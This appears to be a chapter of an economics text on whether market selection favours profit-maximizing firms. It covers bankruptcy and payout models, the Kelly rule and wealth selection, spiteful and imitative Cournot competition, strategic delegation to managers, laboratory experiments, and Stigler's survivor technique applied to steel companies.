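Suppose two delivery companies each start with a reserve of $20,000. The bold company earns an average of $2,000 a year with a standard deviation of $10,000, so about two thirds of its years fall between a loss of $8,000 and a profit of $12,000. The cautious company earns an average of $1,500 a year with a standard deviation of $5,000. Each company closes for good if its reserve reaches zero.

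Assume that profits arrive continuously, follow a bell curve and do not depend on past luck. A firm with average yearly profit *m*, standard deviation *s* and reserve *x* that pays nothing to its owners then has this chance of eventual ruin:

exp(−2*mx*/*s*²)

Here exp(*z*) means about 2.718 raised to the power *z*. The formula has this shape because a firm that loses 20 must first lose 10 and then another 10. If past profits don't affect future ones, the chance of losing 20 is the square of the chance of losing 10, so the chance of ruin must be exp(−*kx*) for some number *k*. Today's chance of ruin must also equal its average value after another year's profit or loss. If profits follow a bell curve, this requires exp(−*km* + *k*²*s*²/2) to equal 1, so *k* is 2*m*/*s*².

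In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) give a version for firms that pay their owners a fixed amount every year. This payout is subtracted from the average profit.

| Yearly payout | Bold company's chance of ruin | Cautious company's chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

If 100 companies of each kind start out and pay out no profits, about 55 bold and 91 cautious ones last forever. An owner who wanted only to survive would pay nothing out and choose the business with the highest ratio of average profit to variance (*s*²), which is 0.02 for the bold company and 0.06 for the cautious one. If the bold company could halve its standard deviation by spending 0.5 a year on insurance, its average profit and standard deviation would match the cautious company's. Anyone who compared only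 average yearly profits would think the insurance was a waste.

This does not by itself refute premise 5, because a closed company earns nothing, so closures reduce average profit in later years. In the distant future, the bold companies will earn an average of 1.1 a year for each one that started, against 1.36 for the cautious ones. Patient owners would therefore prefer the cautious company even if they cared only about expected profit. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the bold company's expected future earnings are worth 27.3 today and the cautious company's 28.4. At 10 percent, the bold company's are worth slightly more, 15.0 against 14.5. Part of the apparent conflict between profit and survival therefore comes from measuring expected profit one year at a time.

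### Why an owner lets a profitable firm run short of cash

The rest of the conflict between survival and profit comes from payouts. A firm that never pays anything out stays open as long as possible and so maximizes the present value of its earnings, but its investors never get any money. Dutta and Radner therefore define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest.

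In Dutta and Radner's model, the owner decides at every moment how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve. An extra dollar in the reserve protects the firm against losses, but this protection is worth less the more the firm already has, while a dollar paid out is always worth a dollar. The owner therefore pays out nothing until the reserve reaches a certain level, which Dutta and Radner call a barrier, and then pays out everything above it.

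A barrier makes ruin certain. Every time the reserve is at the barrier, there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out before it returns to that level. If that chance were 1 percent, only about one firm in 150 would survive 500 such rounds. Dutta and Radner prove that a profit maximizer is "sure to fail in finite time", and that its average life is finite however much money it starts with. A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average has no such barrier, so its reserve may grow until ruin becomes very unlikely.

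The result is less dramatic when worked out in numbers. The table below applies their formulas to the cautious company, with a starting reserve of 20 and an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Barrier | Present value of payouts | Average years until ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.6 | 6 |
| 19.4 | 30.6 | 38 |
| 30 | 26.4 | 172 |
| 40 | 20.6 | 600 |

The profit maximizer sets the barrier at 19.4. Doubling it would reduce the company's value by about a third and add several centuries to its expected life. The company would still be certain to fail eventually, but nobody studying an industry could distinguish it from one that might last forever. Beyond some point, a firm can extend its expected life only by giving up profit.

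When owners can also choose among activities, a profit-maximizing firm's attitude to risk depends on its reserve. Close to ruin, the firm behaves as if it cared only about survival, while at the barrier it chooses the activity with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk. An economist who saw a struggling firm turn cautious therefore could not tell from this whether it was maximizing profit.

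Dutta and Radner assume that every activity carries some risk and that extra capital eventually adds less to yearly earnings than the interest rate. Without the second assumption, an owner might never want to stop reinvesting. Radner's *Profit Maximization with Bankruptcy and Variable Scale* (1996) extends the result to firms whose earnings and risk both change as they grow. He also found an exception, which is that even a maximizer may survive forever if average earnings exceed a limit on how fast owners can take money out.

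Dutta and Radner call their conclusion the opposite of the selection argument, but whether it is depends partly on what "profit" means. Nelson and Winter used "profit" to mean earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that the market would select profit maximizers in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's theory.

### Who pays for the firms that hoard

Firms that keep too much cash still have to attract investors. Suppose investors put 20 into a company and could get payouts with a present value of 24 by investing elsewhere. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur generates payouts worth 30.6, gives investors 24 and keeps 6.6. An entrepreneur who cares about survival can give investors the same 24 by paying them 78 percent of every sum the maximizer would have paid out and leaving the other 22 percent in the company. This company may still have money after losses that would have ruined the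 maximizer. If it then pays out less than its average earnings, it has a chance of lasting forever.

The entrepreneur can do this only because the business earns more than investors require. Dutta and Radner show that some funded firms will have such a surplus if firms vary enough in quality or have no unrecoverable start-up costs. If there were enough equally good firms to absorb all the money available, investors could insist on the full 30.6 and would fund only maximizers. Those firms would still fail one after another, and new maximizers would replace them. Dutta and Radner think this case requires that people can copy the best firm instantly and without limit. They argue that if copying takes any time, some surplus remains.

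They then let a similar group of new firms enter in every period. The number of maximizers levels off because they keep failing, while the number of firms that never fail keeps growing. Eventually, maximizers make up a negligible share of all firms.

That time may be very long. Suppose 100 companies like the cautious one start every year. Ninety-five maximize profit and last 38 years on average, so their number levels off at about 3,600. Half of the other five last forever, which adds an average of 2.5 permanent companies a year. At that rate, the permanent companies would need more than 1,400 years to outnumber the maximizers, and hardly any industry keeps the same technology and customers for that long.

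The number of permanent companies also grows without limit, yet none takes customers from another, because the model leaves out competition for sales. Dutta and Radner reported only preliminary work on such competition, which suggested that it guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of maximizers. In *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, Leoni (2008) models a monopolist with mistaken beliefs about future demand or costs. The monopolist earns less than it could, but its long-run profit stays positive unless its beliefs are extremely wrong. But if a rival with accurate beliefs enters, the monopolist's profit almost certainly falls toward zero.

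The entry result also depends on some people running firms for survival, and a laboratory experiment suggests that some do. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had participants withdraw earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, much as in Dutta and Radner's model. They moved decisively toward the most profitable policy when it also gave a high chance of survival, but persistently kept too much cash when the two goals conflicted sharply.

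Fear of uncertain earnings does not explain the hoarding. In *Supplement to “Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment”* (2014), Oprea calculated that hoarding made people's total earnings more variable than the most profitable policy would have. The participants seem to have valued survival for its own sake. The experiment shows that people have this motive, but it does not show that a capital market would let them act on it, because the participants did not have to persuade investors to fund them.

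### A bet with a positive average that shrinks capital

A firm can also fall behind without running out of capital. Suppose a firm repeatedly stakes all its capital on ventures that are equally likely to gain 60 percent or lose 50 percent. The expected return is 5 percent a period. But one gain and one loss, in either order, turn 100 dollars into 80, so in the long run the capital shrinks by about 11 percent a period.

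If many firms do this for 20 periods, their average capital rises from 100 dollars to 265, while the median firm has about 11 dollars left. Only a quarter of the firms have more than they started with. After 100 periods, only about 3 percent do, and the average is over 13,000 dollars because a few of those firms are enormously rich.

The firm could stake only part of its capital each time and hold the rest in cash.

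| Share of capital at risk | Expected return per period | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One sixth | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| One third | +1.7% | 0 |
| One half | +2.5% | −1.3% |
| All | +5% | −10.6% |

Expected return keeps rising with the stake, but capital grows fastest when the stake is one sixth. The Kelly rule, named after the engineer J. L. Kelly, is to choose the stake that makes capital grow fastest. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives information about the outcome of bets over a communication channel. If the odds are fair, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

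Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given, but in a market the odds depend on what other people buy. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that, even so, a trader whose rule gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than every other rule eventually owns everything. A trader achieves this growth rate by saving at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings among assets according to the true probabilities of the events in which they pay.

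In the earlier example, each year has a 60 percent chance of being wet. Suppose a trader can spend 50 cents on a claim that pays a dollar after a wet year or on one that pays a dollar after a dry year. The expected return is 20 percent on the wet-year claim and −20 percent on the other, so a trader who maximizes expected profit buys only wet-year claims. The first dry year ruins that trader, and the chance of lasting ten years is 0.6 percent. A second trader who puts 60 percent of the money in wet-year claims and 40 percent in dry-year claims expects to earn only 4 percent a year, but the trader's wealth grows by about 2 percent a year in the long run. As the second trader comes to own more of the market, the price of the wet-year claim moves toward 60 cents.

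The trader who splits the money behaves like someone with logarithmic utility, and other rational traders may do worse. Blume and Easley found that markets can drive out rational traders while people whose rules no rational trader would follow survive. This is consistent with their later finding that risk aversion makes no difference to survival in complete markets. The later finding compares equally patient traders who choose how much to save, whereas the earlier one allows for traders who all save at the same rate.

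The distinction between expected profit and survival also applies to investors. J. Bradford De Long and three colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher expected returns than others because they take more risk. Blume and Easley point out that we can't infer from this whether such traders survive.

### Diversified owners and fresh money

An investor who can spread money across many firms has little reason to mind if one fails. Suppose the investor starts with the same capital and each period divides it equally among 100 of the ventures with the 60 percent gain and the 50 percent loss. If their results are independent, the standard deviation of the combined return falls from 55 percent to 5.5 percent, and the capital grows by about 4.9 percent a period. For this investor, the best firm is close to the one with the highest expected return.

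Diversification therefore restores the link between expected profit and investors' wealth. It restores the link between expected profit and firms' behavior only if investors decide how firms behave, and it does not make any particular firm last longer. It also fails when all the ventures lose money at once, as they might in a recession. A manager usually has one job at one firm, so he or she cannot diversify in the same way and may prefer to hoard.

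Investors could also rescue a good company that has had bad luck. With 20 in reserve, the cautious company is worth 30.6 to its owners. If it runs out of money, they can add 20 and gain 10.6, minus the cost of arranging the rescue and the sale value of the company's assets. If investors always do this, profit maximizers can survive indefinitely. Dutta and Radner reply that rescues may become more expensive each time, until investors let the company close.

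Rescue also reverses Friedman's exception for resources from outside, because in Dutta and Radner's model maximizers cannot last without such resources. Whether rescue favors maximizers depends on whether investors can recognize a sound firm, and even ten years of the cautious company's profits would be too noisy for them to tell. Investors who cannot tell bad luck from bad management may dismiss any manager whose losses pass a certain limit. Dutta and Radner point out that profit-maximizing managers would then eventually lose their jobs too.

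Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in, has the opposite effect. Suppose a company with 20 of its owners' money borrows enough to try a venture that gains 60 or loses 80, with equal chances. The venture loses 10 on average. But the owners either gain 60 or lose only 20, so they gain 20 on average and the lenders lose 30. A firm that maximizes its owners' expected profit will take this bet despite the average loss and the even chance of ruin. If the lenders understand the risk, they will demand an extra 60 when the venture succeeds. The owners would then lose 10 on average, so they will turn it down. Limited liability therefore makes expected profit a worse guide to survival unless lenders charge for the risk they bear.

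Firms that hoard cash may be taken over. If the cautious company had built up a reserve of 60, a buyer could pay out about 40 at once, keep the rest in the company, and run it as a profit maximizer would. Dutta and Radner expect this threat to limit hoarding if takeovers are fairly cheap, but to have little effect if a battle for control is expensive or would drive away skilled managers. A successful takeover replaces a policy that favors survival with one that eventually leads to ruin.

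### The number of survivors and their share of the market

A count of surviving firms can give a misleading picture of a market. Suppose 100 firms survive a difficult decade. Ninety of them put survival first and each sell $5 million of goods a year, while the other ten maximize expected profit and each sell $90 million. The maximizers make two thirds of the sales, although they are only a tenth of the survivors. An economist predicting the industry's total output needs to know mainly what those ten firms will do.

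Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the art of profit maximization*, model people who meet at random to compete and lose their place if they go bankrupt. One group maximizes expected profit from each encounter, and the other maximizes the chance of surviving it. In equilibrium, the survival maximizers always make up more than half of the population and may be nearly all of it. Yet the profit maximizers hold at least half of the wealth, and their share can also approach 100 percent.

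In Dutta and Radner's model, by contrast, firms that aim to survive end up with more capital each than profit maximizers, because the maximizers never let their reserves rise above the barrier. But if the extra capital is only idle cash, it makes a firm safer without adding to its sales.

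## Relative profit and binding commitments in markets with few firms

In the bankruptcy models, a firm's survival depended on its own profits and reserves. When only a few firms share a market, survival also depends on how much rivals sell, because a firm that sells more lowers the price for all of them. Premise 5 can then fail even without bad luck, because a firm may give up some of its own profit and still become more likely to outlast its rivals.

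### Losing money while a rival loses more

Two firms make the same product at the same unit cost. Each decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells the total. The margin, meaning price minus unit cost, equals 60 minus total output. If one firm sells 20 units, the other earns (40 − *q*) × *q* by selling *q* units, and this profit is highest when *q* is 20. So if both maximize profit, each sells 20 units at a margin of 20 and earns 400. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium, after Augustin Cournot, who analyzed such markets in 1838.

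If one firm now raises its output to 30, the margin falls to 10, so that firm earns 300 and its rival earns 200. Smaller increases also reduce the rival's profit more than the firm's own. If the firm sells 21 instead of 20, its profit falls by 1 and its rival's falls by 20. The firm was already at its most profitable output, where a small change hardly affects its own profit, but the rival earns less on every unit it sells when the price falls.

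Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called such behavior "spiteful". He showed that Friedman's claim that profit maximization summarizes the conditions for survival is not generally true when firms have market power, meaning they can move the price. A spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

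Whether spite is profitable depends on how close the firms are to failing. If each firm also has fixed costs of 250, both survive when each sells 20. If one then raises its output to 30, it still makes 50, but its rival loses 50. The rival can reduce its loss to 25 by cutting its output to 15, but it will eventually close unless someone supports it, and the survivor can then earn 900 before fixed costs. If fixed costs are only 150, both firms survive and the spiteful one has given up 100 in profit. If they are 350, the spiteful firm ruins itself as well as its rival.

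Selection can also work by rank, for example when investors fund whichever firm did better. Matros and Temzelides (2006) restate Schaffer's test for this case in *Evolution and Walrasian Behavior in Market Games*. A way of behaving is stable if a single firm that departs from it does no better than the firms that stick to it. Both firms in the example have the same margin, so the gap between their profits is the margin times the difference in their outputs. If one sells 30 and the other sells *t*, the first firm's profit minus the second's is (30 − *t*)². This is never negative, so a firm that sells 30 never earns less than its rival. But if both firms sell 30, the price equals unit cost and neither makes a profit.

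This is the textbook output for perfect competition, although there are only two firms and neither maximizes its profit. Alchian's point that success depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors therefore has a stronger implication here than in the chair trade. A firm can move ahead of its rival by earning less, whereas a workshop in the chair trade moved ahead by earning more.

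With many firms, the conflict between absolute and relative profit largely disappears. Matros and Temzelides explain that someone without market power can hardly affect anyone else's results, so the best way to get ahead of others is to do as well as possible. With 100 firms in the example, profit maximizers would sell about 59.4 units in total and firms competing for rank would sell 60.

### Copying the more profitable firm

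Output can rise to the competitive level without any firm closing or wanting to harm its rival. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo 1997) models firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the last period, except that now and then one of them tries something else by mistake. Economists call the outcome in which price equals marginal cost "Walrasian". In the table, one of the two firms occasionally raises its output by 5 and the other copies it.

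| Outputs | Margin | Profit of the larger seller | Profit of the smaller seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 25 and 20 | 15 | 375 | 300 |
| 25 and 25 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| 30 and 25 | 5 | 150 | 125 |
| 30 and 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 and 30 | −5 | −175 | −150 |

At each step up to 30, one firm copies a more profitable rival, yet both end up with zero profit. In the last row, the firm that went above 30 has the larger loss and returns to 30. Similarly, a firm that cut its output from 30 to 20 would earn 200 against its rival's 300 and would go back. A single mistake can take the firms from any shared output to 30, but moving them away from 30 takes at least two mistakes close together. If mistakes are rare, both firms therefore produce 30 almost all the time.

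Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to more situations, including the use of common resources. For instance, when fishing boats share a stock, the boat that fishes hardest leaves fewer fish for everyone but still lands the largest catch. If the other crews copy it, they may all catch less.

Vega-Redondo's result requires the firms to have identical costs. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved that it no longer holds if costs differ even slightly. Suppose both firms sell 30 and one firm's unit cost is lower by 1. If that firm cuts its output to 29, it earns 58 while its rival earns 30, so the rival copies the cut, mistaking the benefit of low costs for a benefit of low output. If firms adjust output in small enough steps, copying can lower output as well as raise it,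 and the firms spend some of their time at every shared output. However, when Apesteguia and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, the competitive outcome still predicted behavior well.

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, showed that whom a firm copies matters more than the exact rule it uses for copying. In one town, a firm sells 30 units and earns 300, while its rival sells 20 and earns 200. In a similar town, two firms sell 20 each and earn 400 each. The rival in the first town will want to copy the firm that sells 30, but if that firm looks at the other town, it will go back to selling 20. Firms that copy their own rivals therefore end up at the competitive output, whereas firms that copy others in the same position elsewhere end up at the Cournot equilibrium.

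The same reasoning applies to outside capital. An investor who can choose only between the two local firms would prefer the one earning 300, but an investor who can choose among firms in all towns would prefer a firm earning 400. Spite is therefore a poor way to attract money from people who can invest anywhere, and it works best where local rivals compete for the same customers, loans or managers.

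### Laboratory markets

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997), an early version of their 1999 article, Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested imitation with 120 participants in Berlin. Each market had four firms and lasted 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, with a minimum of zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. Profit maximizers would have sold 79.2 units in total, and the competitive output was 99. A chance device let participants change their output in about two thirds of the periods. The treatments differed in what participants knew.

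| What participants knew | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|
| Costs, demand and rivals' total output | 82.6 |
| Costs, demand and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Only their own profit | 93.6 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and some general facts about the market | 96.4 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and nothing about the market | 138.9 |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because they differ only in whether participants could see how each rival was doing. Having this information raised output by nearly half the distance from the Cournot to the competitive level. The other rows are harder to interpret. Participants who saw only their own profit could not imitate anyone, yet they also sold far more than profit maximizers would have, so ignorance accounts for part of the high output. Participants in the last row lost money in almost every period,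 and Huck and colleagues suspected that some did not understand the situation. Overproducing also carried little risk, since nobody could lose more than 1 per unit.

When participants knew costs and demand and saw each rival's results, their changes in output followed the most profitable reply and the rivals' average output much more closely than the most successful rival's output. Huck and colleagues thought a minority of pure imitators might have caused the increase.

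They saw a lesson for competition policy, since regulators often let trade associations publish only industry totals for fear that detailed information about rivals will help firms collude. In the experiment, no group managed to collude, and detailed information made markets more competitive. In a further experiment, reported in *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) again found more competition when firms saw their rivals' individual actions and profits instead of averages.

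Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) tested whether it matters whom people can copy. In their experiment in Bonn, 162 participants played 60 periods in three-firm markets, with new rivals each period. They chose among five outputs without knowing how profit depended on output. The Cournot output was 30 per firm and the competitive output was 40. Over the last 30 periods, participants who saw their own rivals' results chose 33.6 on average, those who saw the results of people in the same position in other markets chose 30.7, and those who saw both chose 32.3.

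The order matches the theory, but the effect was only about a third of the predicted size. The average of 30.7 is also weak evidence that copying firms in other markets leads to the Cournot output, because someone choosing at random among the five outputs would average 29.8. The evidence from individual choices is better. When participants copied an output they had seen, they picked the most successful one between 75 and 89 percent of the time. About a tenth of participants imitated almost constantly. Participants also imitated their direct rivals more than they imitated people in other markets, which Apesteguia and colleagues could not explain.

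Forty or sixty periods may be too few to show where such markets settle. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (Daniel Friedman, not Milton) ran 1,200 four-second periods and found that the strongly competitive behavior of the first 50 did not last. People with longer memories can notice that everyone earned more when everyone sold less, whereas firms in Vega-Redondo's model look back only one period. But Oechssler, Roomets and Roth concluded that "four remain many" even after 1,200 periods, so imitation may keep a market of four firms competitive much longer than a market of two.

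### Paying a manager to sell too much

In Schaffer's kind of competition, the rival kept selling 20 while the other firm sold 30. But the rival's most profitable reply to 30 is 15. If it cuts back to 15, the margin rises from 10 to 15 and the firm selling 30 earns 450, more than the 400 it earned as an ordinary profit maximizer. Selling 30 thus lowers the firm's profit by 100 if the rival keeps selling 20 and raises it by 50 if the rival cuts back to 15.

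The rival will give way only if it expects the firm to keep selling 30. An imitator is one kind of firm that would. According to the slides *Imitation Dynamics in Cournot Games with Heterogenous Players*, Schipper showed in 2009 that imitators do better in the long run than firms that always choose their most profitable reply. If an imitator in the example drifts up to 30, its rival will sell 15 and earn 225. That is half what the imitator earns, so the imitator has no reason to change.

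An owner can achieve the same thing on purpose through strategic delegation, which means giving a manager a goal other than profit in order to change how rivals behave. John Vickers introduced the idea in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analyzed owners who care only about profit but reward their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If the weight on profit is α, the price is *p* and the unit cost is *c*, a manager who sells *q* units tries to maximize

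α(*p* − *c*)*q* + (1 − α)*pq* = (*p* − α*c*)*q*

The manager therefore acts as if each unit cost α*c* instead of *c*. If the true unit cost in the example is 40 and one owner puts a weight of 62.5 percent on profit, that owner's manager acts as if the unit cost were 25 and sells more than a profit maximizer would at any given output of the rival. If the rival knows this and maximizes profit, the two firms settle at outputs of 30 and 15 and earn profits of 450 and 225.

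The manager does not choose the most profitable output for the day, since against a rival that sells 15, the firm could earn about 506 by selling 22.5. But the rival sells 15 only because it knows that the manager will not sell 22.5. An economist who examined the manager's decisions would conclude that the firm failed to maximize profit, even though the owner chose the most profitable contract available.

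The other owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best contract given the other's, both put a weight of 70 percent on profit, and their managers act as if the unit cost were 28. Each firm sells 24 at a margin of 12 and earns 288. Both owners would earn more if neither had delegated, but an owner who alone went back to a profit-maximizing manager would sell 16 to the rival's 28 and earn only 256.

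Economists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini found that firms may escape it if owners have to bargain with managers over their contracts. Depending on the managers' bargaining power and how similar the products are, both firms may then end up maximizing profit.

Fershtman and Judd explain that the owner does not simply order the manager to sell 30 because owners write contracts before they know demand and costs, and they want managers to respond to conditions as they arise. If the firms' costs are unknown in advance and unrelated to each other, owners have less incentive to delegate and move their managers less far from profit maximization. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it has no strategic reason to depart from profit maximization.

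### When firms compete on price

If firms sell different products and compete by setting prices, the best commitment is the opposite. Suppose 40 customers each buy from one of two firms, and each firm's sales equal 20 minus its own margin plus its rival's. If both firms maximize profit, each sets a margin of 20, sells 20 units and earns 400, as before.

Now one owner makes the manager act as if each unit cost 15 more than it does, for example by penalizing high sales. That firm raises its margin to 30. The rival can then raise its own price without losing too many customers, and does best with a margin of 25. The committed firm sells only 15 units but earns 450. Its rival does even better, selling 25 units and earning 625. If both owners choose their best contracts, the managers act as if each unit cost 20 more, both margins rise to 40, and each firm earns 800. (This assumes that customers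 keep buying at those prices.)

The reversal occurs because rivals respond differently to quantities and prices. A firm that expects its rival to produce more will usually produce less, so an owner gains by looking aggressive. A firm that expects its rival to charge more will usually charge more too, so an owner gains by looking restrained. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms that compete in quantities behave more like perfect competitors, and firms that compete in prices behave more like colluders.

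Selection by profit rank would not favor the restrained firm, since its rival earns more. Restraint would spread only if selection depended on absolute profit, for instance because investors compared the restrained firm with firms in other markets.

The result depends on the manager only acting as if costs were higher. If the firm really had to pay 15 more per unit, both firms would charge the same prices and sell the same amounts as with the penalty, but the firm would keep 15 per unit instead of 30, so its profit would be 225 instead of 450. In this example, any real increase in cost, however small, lowers a firm's profit because the rival's higher price never fully makes up for it.

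### Whether rivals see the commitment and believe it

The main objection to the theory is that a contract cannot influence a rival who doesn't know about it. Michael Katz examined this problem in 1991. In the quantity example, a rival who cannot see the contract will sell 20 regardless of its terms. The owner then does best with a manager who also sells 20, so secret delegation brings no gain.

Even an announced contract works as a commitment only if the owner cannot easily change it in private. If the rival believes the announcement and sells 15, the owner can secretly tell the manager to sell 22.5 and earn 506 instead of 450. A rival that suspects this will sell 18.75, the best reply to 22.5, and the owner's best output then becomes about 20.6. If both sides keep reasoning this way, they end up back at 20 each.

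Fershtman and Judd had assumed in 1987 that managers know one another's contracts. They argued that firms rarely change these contracts, so managers would eventually learn one another's true incentives by competing repeatedly, and that owners would want rivals to know the contracts. But they acknowledged that repeated competition creates many other possibilities that their model leaves out. For example, a rival that expects to meet the same firm for years might accept low profits for a while rather than cut back to 15, hoping that firm's owner will replace the manager.

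A person's character is harder to change than a contract. In 2007, Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved that in almost every strategic situation, some degree of almost any motive besides maximizing one's actual payoff benefits the person who has it, because of how others respond. So if people with higher payoffs become more common, the population will not converge on payoff maximizers. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel also showed that payoff maximizers need not take over when people observe one another's motives only imperfectly.

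Managers who depart from profit maximization can spread even if rivals only sometimes recognize them. Suppose there are many towns with two firms each, where almost all managers maximize profit but a few act as if the unit cost were 12 lower. If rivals recognize such a manager, the firm earns 448 instead of 400 and the type spreads. If rivals do not and keep selling 20 units, it earns 364. The distortion therefore raises average profit only if rivals recognize it more than about 43 percent of the time. A smaller distortion requires less recognition because it loses very little profit when unrecognized and can still influence rivals. A manager who acts as if the unit cost were only 1 lower earns about 406 when recognized and 399.75 when not, so rivals need to recognize this type less than 4 percent of the time.

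If rivals always recognize a manager's type, selection for higher profit among these towns will lead to managers who act as if the unit cost were 12 lower than it is. Every firm will then earn 288, which is less than it earned when everyone maximized profit.

Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested delegation in a laboratory in 2004. Participants playing owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a bonus for sales, and participants playing managers then chose outputs. The theory predicted that owners would choose the sales bonus, but they rarely did. The owners' choice made sense because, when only one manager had the bonus, the managers did not choose the predicted outputs.

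In this example, the owner's gain depends on the rival's manager. Selling 30 units earns more than 400 only if the rival sells fewer than about 16.7, which is more than two thirds of the predicted cut from 20 to 15. A manager who resents earning half as much as a competitor might refuse, even at some cost. The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that rivals give way, but it does not show how experienced companies would react to a competitor that has pursued market share for decades.

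### Goals that bring a competitive advantage

Strategic delegation favors goals that cost the firm little in themselves but change what it does, provided that rivals can recognize the goal and respond in a way that helps the firm. A manager's pride in running the largest company in the industry could meet these conditions where firms compete on quantity, as could a dislike of discounting where they compete on price. Some of the Oxford businessmen had a near-moral objection to selling below cost, which may have been profitable if their rivals knew of it and set higher prices as a result.

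Outsiders often find it hard to tell which kind of goal would help a company. A cement company commits to quantities when it builds a plant and to prices when it signs contracts, so both a taste for growth and a reluctance to cut prices might have strategic value. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a company's unusual goal has survived than at predicting which goals will survive.

In this theory, publicly committing to a goal does not by itself make the goal profitable. If a firm that competes on price promises to give away 15 for every unit it sells, and neither customers nor workers reward it for doing so, its profit falls from 400 to 225. Publicity can even lower profit. In the quantity example, suppose a firm's manager holds back production on principle, acting as if each unit cost 15 more. If the rival does not know this, the firm sells 12.5 units and earns about 344. If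 the rival knows, it expands from 20 units to 25, and the firm sells 10 and earns 250.

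## Inferring efficiency from survival

Outsiders can rarely tell in advance which goals, sizes or practices will help a company, so economists often look at which ones spread and reason backward. If competition removed all inefficient firms, any kind of firm that kept its place in the market would have to be efficient. Stigler (1958), in *The Economies of Scale*, turned this reversed selection argument into a method of measurement called the survivor technique.

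Stigler wanted to know how large a company has to be to produce cheaply. Company accounts are a poor guide. Suppose a workshop's location saves it 3,000 dollars a year, and a buyer who wants a 10 percent return pays an extra 30,000 dollars for it. The return on that money is now one of the new owner's costs, so the workshop looks no cheaper to run than its rivals. Engineers can estimate what a larger furnace saves, but not what it costs to manage the people around it. With the survivor technique, Stigler ignored costs and looked only at which firms were gaining market share.

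### Steel companies from 1930 to 1951

To infer efficiency from survival, a researcher sorts the firms in an industry into size classes and calculates each class's share of the industry's output at two or more dates. Classes whose share grows or holds steady count as efficient, and those whose share falls count as inefficient. Stigler, as quoted in *Diseconomies of Scale*, wrote that competition between sizes "sifts out the more efficient enterprises".

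His main example was the American steel industry. He sorted companies into classes by their share of the industry's capacity to make steel ingots, then added up the shares in each class.

| Size of company (percent of industry capacity) | Class's share in 1930 | 1938 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 1 to 2.5 | 13.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 10.6% | 16.6% | 22.2% |
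| 5 to 10 | 11.2% | 14.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 to 25 | 13.2% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| Over 25 | 38.7% | 35.9% | 34.5% |

Stigler inferred that the smallest companies were at a serious disadvantage and that those with shares of 0.5 to 2.5 percent were at a milder one. U.S. Steel, the only company in the top class, had also lost share, so he considered it too large. Companies with 2.5 to 25 percent raised their combined share from 35 to 46 percent, and he treated that whole range as efficient. Joe Bain, who had asked companies for their own estimates, reached a similar minimum. According to Peltzman (1977), both put the smallest efficient steel company at about 2 percent of national output.

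The individual classes are much less steady than the combined range. Only four of the seven moved in the same direction before and after 1938. A researcher starting in 1938 would have called companies with 0.5 to 2.5 percent efficient and those with 5 to 10 percent inefficient. But for the shares to add up, the 5-to-10 class must have contained only two companies in 1938 and one in 1951. A single company slipping from 5.1 percent to 4.9 would explain most of the drop in its old class and most of the rise in the class below.

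U.S. Steel's decline may not have been a sign of high costs either. A merger created the company in 1901 with about 60 percent of the country's primary steel capacity. Suppose a dominant company can sell 60 tons at a margin of $10 a ton or 50 tons at a margin of $15. It earns $600 or $750, so it does better to keep the price up and let rivals expand. Such a company can lose market share for decades while maximizing its profit.

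Measuring size as a percentage of the industry also hides growth. If steel output doubles, a company that keeps a 2 percent share makes twice as many tons. *Diseconomies of Scale* points out that if an industry had an optimum firm size, the number of firms should rise as the economy grows. Instead, as the economist Robert Lucas observed, firms mostly meet changes in demand by changing their size.

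### Later estimates

Other economists soon applied the technique more widely. In *Estimation of Optimum Size of Plant by the Survivor Technique*, Saving (1961) estimated optimum plant sizes for 89 American manufacturing industries. Studying plants instead of companies removes some of the difficulty, because a company's bargaining power with banks or suppliers can help all its plants, whatever their size.

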